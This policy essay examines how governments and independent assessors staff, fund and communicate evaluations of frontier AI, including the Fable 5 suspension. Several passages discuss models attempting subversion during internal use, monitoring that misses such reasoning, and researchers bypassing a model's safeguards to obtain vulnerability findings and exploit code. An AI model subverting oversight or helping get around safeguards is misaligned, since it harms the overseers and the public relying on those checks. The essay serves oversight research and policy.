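Checking a claim that a new model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus takes several kinds of expertise. A virologist can write a question about a failed cell culture and judge whether the model's answer would rescue it, but she may not know how to get the model's best answer. A machine-learning engineer does that by giving the model tools, changing its instructions and letting it try again. A statistician then works out whether any improvement over the previous model could be due to chance, and someone has to explain all this briefly to a minister.

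| Task | What it involves | Permanent or bought in? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering and elicitation | Building tests and getting the model's best performance | Permanent, because a new model may arrive at a few days' notice |
| Biology and chemistry | Writing questions and grading answers | A few permanent experts, with specialists hired as needed |
| Cyber security | Building simulated networks and checking that a break-in was real | Permanent, with contractors for unusual systems |
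| Statistics | Choosing how many runs to do and calculating the uncertainty | Permanent |
| Incident investigation | Reconstructing from logs what agents did | A small permanent team, with extra help after a large incident |
| Organisational audit | Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules | Mostly bought in, from people who have audited other industries |
| Classified work | Comparing a model's abilities with secret information about threats | Permanent government staff with security clearance |
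| Writing for ministers | Explaining a finding and its limits briefly | Permanent |

Someone on the permanent staff must also be able to tell whether a contractor has done good work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that quality control becomes harder when a public body pays outsiders to develop a test and knows too little about how they did it. They also note that some private staff can get security clearance, but that work on the most sensitive material has to stay inside government. Many biology tests need no clearance, because they cover ordinary laboratory problems.

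Britain may move some incident investigation to a separate body. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the government has set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

### What the assessors have

AISI's £66 million a year pays for more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026), its parent department, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but doesn't give the number of years this covers.

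AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It can use this for open-weight models and its own research, but the computing is less useful for testing closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A closed model normally stays on its developer's machines and testers send it tasks over the internet, so the developer still limits how many questions AISI can put to it.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years, and that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth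 of AISI's, probably because it leaves out the loan. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Obernolte, the congressman behind the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year.

The European Commission said in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators. In six months, donors promised METR about $71 million, seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, though the promises may cover several years of work. Apollo has committed six people to OpenAI but also has other clients. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of models from both Meta and OpenAI between May and July 2026.

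The developers are much bigger than their independent assessors. Anthropic had 3,000 employees in December 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*) and has probably grown since. Even 3,000 is 500 employees for each of the six METR staff now working there, not counting Anthropic's roughly 30,000 AI agents.

### Six people for four months

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI shows what a small team can do. Six people each working 40 hours a week for four months put in about 4,000 hours. If a quarter of that is spent learning OpenAI's systems, attending meetings and writing two reports, they have 3,000 hours left, or 750 for each of the four claims. The table uses invented but plausible figures for how long each job takes.

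| Claim | What 750 hours could cover | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | The scoring rules of 100 training exercises at 5 hours each, and 1,500 of the model's attempts at 10 minutes each | Even if all 100 are clean, about 3% of the remaining exercises could reward it |
| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | Six new tests at 100 hours each, and 150 hours to study the results | A seventh test might have succeeded |
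| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | 3,000 sessions of internal work at 15 minutes each | The model may have attempted it in any session that nobody read |
| OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind subversion | 250 planted examples at 2 hours each, and 250 hours to study the ones that monitoring missed | A model's real reasoning may be subtler than the examples |

The claim about internal use is the hardest to check by reading. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran the model in a million sessions, and the model attempted subversion in 10 of them. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would have only a 3% chance of including an attempt. But if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 2,000 sessions, including eight of those 10, Apollo could read them all in 500 hours and find the eight attempts. Apollo would almost certainly miss the other two, but eight would be more than enough to refute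 the claim.

After Anthropic gave METR access, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get resident teams of examiners with rotating staff, and predicted that METR's people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but what they present as assurance about the rest is sampling error.

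Krell is right if the job is to audit the whole company, but an assessor can instead pick the few claims that a release depends on and sample the evidence for those. If she samples at random, she can also estimate how much she may have missed. Krell's auditors couldn't do this because they looked only where they had time to. More auditors wouldn't necessarily have helped. JPMorgan's regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank and still failed to ask for the trading unit's missing results.

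METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI is encouraging because two researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring in only about 240 working hours between them. But they were looking for flaws, and one flaw is enough to show that a monitoring system can fail, while showing that it seldom fails takes far more work. A minister should therefore give more weight to a small team that reports a problem than to one that reports finding none.

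### Days instead of weeks

Outside testers can have much less time than embedded teams, which have months. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with a usage limit, which they reached before they could run a large test.

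Tests were also becoming more expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a test can badly understate what an agent can do if it stops the agent too soon. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For models from the past year, the trend in this measure was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, so a government that relied on the cheaper tests would have underestimated both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

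Longer tasks cost more because an agent generally needs more tokens for work that takes a person longer. According to AISI, an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. AISI has shown this only for hacking and software tasks, with a lot of variation between tasks. On a set of health questions, extra computing hardly helped.

Suppose four testers share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute for five days. Each can use 1.8 billion tokens, which is enough for 720 attempts with the low limit but only 36 with the high one. The short attempts would precisely measure a model that has been stopped too early, while the long ones would better show what the model can do but give little idea of how reliably it can do it. A thousand long attempts would take one tester more than four months on her share of the connection and,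 at $5 per million tokens, would cost $250,000.

Testers can save some tokens by deciding when to stop as the results come in, as AISI suggests. If a model solves an easy task in all of its first 20 attempts and a harder one in nine of 20, the tester will learn very little from further attempts at the easy task and should spend the remaining tokens on the harder one.

Some costs have nothing to do with computing. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that was asked to build a harder hacking test around serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to a fifth of CAISI's annual funding from Congress. An AI company suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead,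 which would save money but could put real systems at risk.

More money wouldn't necessarily give testers more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testing periods are short and connections are limited because developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

### Getting more from the same people

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that testers should not wait until just before release, because a model can do harm during training or internal tests. A team based permanently at a developer could start earlier and would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. But putting six people at each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly a third as many as AISI's whole technical staff.

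Assessors can also share their tests. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running them, which saves other institutes from building their own. Sharing the questions is riskier, because a developer might train its next model on them. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, this could already be happening. A fault in a shared test would also mislead everyone who used it, so institutes might do better to share the software but write some of their own questions.

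AI could do much of the reading. Suppose an AI reviewer goes through the million sessions at OpenAI, catches nine of the 10 attempts at subversion, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions. Apollo would then have to check nine real cases and about 10,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than three times the hours Apollo has for that claim. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.1%, checking would take about 250 hours.

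The choice of reviewing model also matters. OpenAI's own model may miss the same things as OpenAI's monitoring, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. Anthropic's model might be more critical, but OpenAI would probably not want to send its training records to a rival. An open-weight model could run on OpenAI's premises, so the records would not have to leave. It would be a weaker reviewer, though, at least on cyber matters, where AISI found that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. An assessor could hide some known cases among the records, have two different models read the same set, and count how many of those cases each one missed.

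Finally, countries could divide the work, with Britain concentrating on hacking, for example, and another country on biology. AISI and CAISI already have an agreement to share research and testing, but Transformer found that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have made findings that the companies left out. A country that specialises also has to rely on its partners for everything else, and a partner can stop sharing, much as CAISI stopped publishing.

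### Where the experts come from

Many of the people best qualified to assess a developer have worked for one. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work at OpenAI on aligning its models. Their experience is useful, but the public may wonder whether they will be strict enough with former colleagues.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Governments would have trouble finding staff if they excluded everyone who had worked for an AI developer. A CAISI job notice invokes special hiring powers for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

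President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to join CAISI for "tours of duty". Such temporary appointments would make recruitment easier but independence harder to show, because someone who joins for two years may expect to work for a developer afterwards.

An institute could instead hire physicists or security researchers who have never worked for a developer and teach them elicitation. Training them takes time, and developers may hire them away once they are good at it. A mixed team is more practical, if conflict-of-interest rules determine who has the final say on each company.

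### Countries that can't test for themselves

Only a few governments can consider doing independent assessments of frontier AI. The UN panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries.

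A small country probably doesn't need its own AISI. Five people at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year. They could read other institutes' reports critically and tell ministers which findings applied at home. They could also test released models on problems that the UK and US are likely to neglect, such as whether a medical chatbot works in the local language and gives accurate information about local diseases. But they couldn't examine an unreleased model, or check how well AISI or METR had done so. For that, the country would have to pool its staff with its neighbours' and persuade developers to give the joint team access, or rely on foreign assessors.

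## How uncertain findings reach a government decision

A minister who relies on someone else's assessment will usually read only a page or two of it. The wording of those pages largely determines whether she understands how uncertain the assessment is. Climate scientists, risk analysts and auditors each have a system for expressing uncertainty, and an assessor of AI risk could use all three.

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model gives novices little help in growing a virus. Its evidence is an unpublished trial in which 60 novices worked with the model and 60 without it. Six succeeded with the model and five without. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the model to 13 points better, so the model could slightly hinder novices or more than double their chance of success.

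### The climate panel's two scales

IPCC authors use one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

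The virus trial should be assessed for both likelihood and confidence. If an assessor starts with no view either way, the figures give a 94% chance that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 points, which makes it "very likely". But the calculation assumes that the trial was sound. The developer ran it, nobody has repeated it and no outsider has seen the data, so confidence should be low. A minister who saw only "very likely" would be badly misled. IPCC authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high, and flag any exceptions. A panel that followed them would probably leave out "very likely" and write "limited evidence, low confidence".

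Readers often misunderstand probability words such as "very likely". In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Letting people consult the IPCC's definitions helped little, but printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped more. The researchers found the same pattern in a 2014 study across 24 countries.

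Assessors of AI risk should therefore state probabilities as numbers, often in narrower ranges than the IPCC's. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers both a 9% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance, and a minister might reasonably hold a model back at 9% but release it at one in a million.

### Weighting experts by their record

When data are scarce, an assessor can ask experts to estimate probabilities. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well.

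Each expert answers some questions to which the organisers know the answers and she does not. For each one she gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time. Her figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke measures how far she misses with

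D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln( sᵢ / pᵢ )

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i, and sᵢ is the share that did. Her score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck.

With 20 questions, an expert whose intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the answers has a D of zero and a perfect score of 1. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain 4, 6, 6 and 4 has a D of 12.4 and a score of about 0.006. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get much weight with ranges too wide to be useful. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

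Suppose three experts read the developer's summary of the virus trial and put the chance that the model would prove dangerous at 1%, 6% and 15%. The simple average of their estimates is 7.3%. If the estimates are weighted 0.7, 0.3 and zero based on the experts' track records, the average is 2.5%.

The second number is better only if the test questions measure the right skill. Volcanologists have used Cooke's method on the island of Montserrat since the 1990s, and they can regularly check their forecasts against what the volcano does. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that performance weights usually beat equal weights across 33 professional studies, although an earlier analysis by Robert Clemen had found no consistent advantage on new questions. A panel on AI risk could test its experts by asking them to predict AI test results that a public institute was about to publish. But someone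 who predicts hacking scores well may know little about what a novice can do in a laboratory, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw questions from. Weighting also adds no evidence. All three experts read the same summary, so a fault in the trial could mislead all of them.

### The auditor's four opinions

A financial auditor gives one of four opinions on a company's accounts, depending on what she found and whether she saw enough to judge.

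| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | The same opinion on the virus trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | She has enough evidence, and the accounts are fair | She regraded the recordings and agrees with the developer |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one important item that is wrong or that she couldn't check | The results hold, but she couldn't check how the developer recruited the novices |
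| Adverse | The accounts are wrong in ways that affect the whole picture | The developer miscounted so many successes that its claim is wrong |
| Disclaimer | She couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole picture | She saw only the developer's summary |

A disclaimer is the honest opinion for an assessor who has seen only a summary, and it doesn't imply that she suspects the developer. She might otherwise write that she "found no evidence of danger", which is true but would lead readers to think she had searched for such evidence.

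The effect of an auditor's disclaimer of opinion depends on the rules. America's securities regulator won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion on them. But auditors disclaimed an opinion on the Pentagon's accounts every year from 2018 to 2024, and Congress kept funding the department. A disclaimer about an AI model would have little effect unless a law or a large customer made it grounds for delay.

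The auditor's opinion also concerns the developer's claim, but a minister needs to know how dangerous the model is. In the spring, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. One opinion can't express both judgments, so an assessor should give one on the developer's claim and another on the model. For the virus trial, she could write: "We disclaim an opinion on the developer's trial because we saw only a summary. Three experts put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1% to 15%. We have low confidence in this range."

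### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence before concluding that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before concluding that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

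Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let someone else, such as an elected minister, decide whether it is high enough to act on. Rudner had anticipated this reply and thought that scientists would still have to accept something, since a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has accepted that the evidence supports 6%.

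Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists had examined the same slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting more of the doubtful slides as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers. Pathologists make that choice before anyone calculates a probability, so a minister who is given only the probability doesn't learn about it.

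The same thing could happen in the virus trial. If four of the novices who used the model grew cultures that might or might not count as successes, their group's result is either six or ten out of 60. Ten would be double the result without the model.

Jeffrey's reply still works for the last step, where an adviser can leave the acceptable level of risk to ministers and report how the result changes under each grading rule. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an assessor makes hundreds of small choices and can't report them all. She should report the ones that could change the decision, and she needs some idea of the minister's threshold to identify them.

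### A decision with a 5% threshold

Suppose the minister can delay the model or allow its release. Delay does 1 unit of harm, because people go without a useful product. Release does no harm if the model is safe and 20 units if it is dangerous. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, the expected harm from release is 20p. She should delay if p is above 5%, because the expected harm from release is then more than 1.

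The experts' range of 1% to 15% doesn't determine whether to release, because the expected cost of release is 0.2 at one end and 3 at the other. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help either, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary midpoint is 8%, which favours delay. The geometric midpoint, which people who work with small probabilities often use, is the square root of 1% × 15%, or 3.9%, which favours release. The simple and weighted averages of the three experts' estimates, 7.3% and 2.5%, also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A panel that gives only a range therefore leaves the decision to whoever picks the averaging method, who may be a junior official.

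More evidence could help, and the minister can work out how much it would be worth. If she could learn for certain whether the model was dangerous, she would delay only the dangerous ones, at an expected cost of p. Without that knowledge she takes the cheaper of the two options, so the value of perfect information is

min(1, 20p) − p

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without more evidence | Value of perfect information |
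|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19 |
| 5% | Either | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| 6% | Delay | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| 15% | Delay | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |

Access to the developer's evidence is therefore most valuable near the 5% threshold. Its value falls quickly below the threshold but slowly above it, because at 15% the minister would be delaying a model that is probably safe, and with the evidence she could avoid that delay.

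Real evidence is imperfect. An assessment that raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones is worth 0.73 if the probability of danger before the assessment is 6%, but only 0.07 if it is 1%. At 0.5% the assessment is worth nothing, because the chance of danger would be only 4.3% even after an alarm, and the minister would release the model anyway.

This example assumes that delay removes the danger, but a dangerous model stays dangerous until someone fixes it. It also leaves out the time and money an assessment takes, and options such as releasing the model only to trusted customers. It doesn't distinguish a model that runs on the developer's own computers, which the developer can switch off, from an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The most important assumption is that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as a delay, and people who agree on every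 probability can still disagree about that number. If it were 2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.05%, and no test described so far could show that a model was below it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government made a decision of this kind in about a day. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Lutnick lifted the controls 18 days later.

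The main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells its own AI models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Both sides accepted that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the technique produced ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in these conclusions and chose Moussouris itself, but anyone with Amazon's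 report could have repeated the comparison on models already on the market without access to Anthropic's files.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so Fable might pose the same danger if people could easily get around them. Amazon's report showed only a narrow bypass, but an official could reasonably have worried that if outsiders had found one within days of the release, worse ones might exist.

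Another reason given in Lutnick's letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought that public evidence about the models' hacking abilities partly supported the finding of risk, but that using the finding to restrict every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

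It is hard to tell who assessed the evidence. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings before the order and that the administration judged them sufficient. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order and said the rules didn't require a review. By then, CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments.

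The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without detailing the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

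The reasons for the reversal are no clearer. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. By 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls but gave no criteria for doing so, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

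Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's praise covers the safeguards already in place when the government issued its order, which makes the order harder to understand. The government may have changed its mind about the bypass, been satisfied by the new filter, or got the promises it wanted. An outside auditor would lack the evidence to give an opinion on either the order or its reversal.

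Politics may have played a part too. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that hostility to the company raised "serious questions" about the administration's motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). No public evidence shows that the motive was political, but the government could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had published its assessment.

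### Secret advice and public reports

There are good reasons to advise a minister in secret. Advisers can describe how to bypass a safeguard without teaching criminals to do it, use intelligence about foreign hackers, and admit doubts that they might hide from the press. They can also work faster because they don't have to prepare a version for publication.

Outsiders cannot correct a secret assessment. In the Fable case, secrecy may also have weakened the government's argument. Anthropic published its comparison with other models and the government published nothing comparable, so the public learned even CAISI's verdict from Anthropic, the company CAISI had assessed.

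Secrecy also makes it easier for a government to leave out its advisers' doubts. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The estimate included caveats and dissents, but the public version omitted many of them, so readers thought the agencies were more certain than they were. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons.

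A government can keep the dangerous details secret and still publish the rest. In June the US government could have stated who had assessed Amazon's report, whether the assessors had tried the same task on other models, and how confident they were, without describing the technique. Four members of Congress asked for much of this on 18 June, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked to see the technical evaluations and to know who had helped prepare them, what standard of evidence Lutnick had applied, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability.

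### Doubt as an excuse

People can use uncertainty to put off a decision they dislike. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product," when the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong. The industry kept asking for more research and more proof. In the example of the 5% threshold, this amounts to refusing to act until the probability is close to 100%, however serious a mistake would be. An AI developer can use the tactic more effectively than a tobacco company could, because it may hold the only test results that would provide that proof.

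Others use uncertainty to hurry a decision through. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, conceded that nobody could be sure how soon Iraq might get nuclear weapons, but added, "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". On this reasoning, any probability above zero justifies acting, and the harm that acting might do hardly counts. Anthropic accused the government of something similar in June. It argued that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and that withdrawing models over flaws like Fable's would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. The company was defending its own product, but its point is fair if a single narrow bypass is enough to withdraw a model.

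Neither kind of argument includes an estimate of the probability or of the harm a mistake in either direction would cause. An adviser can make both arguments harder to sustain by writing down what evidence would change the advice and how long it would take to get. A minister could then suspend a model for a week while officials tried Amazon's technique on competing models. The suspension would end automatically unless she published a reason to extend it. She could also set a deadline for any further research she requested, and then decide with whatever evidence she had.
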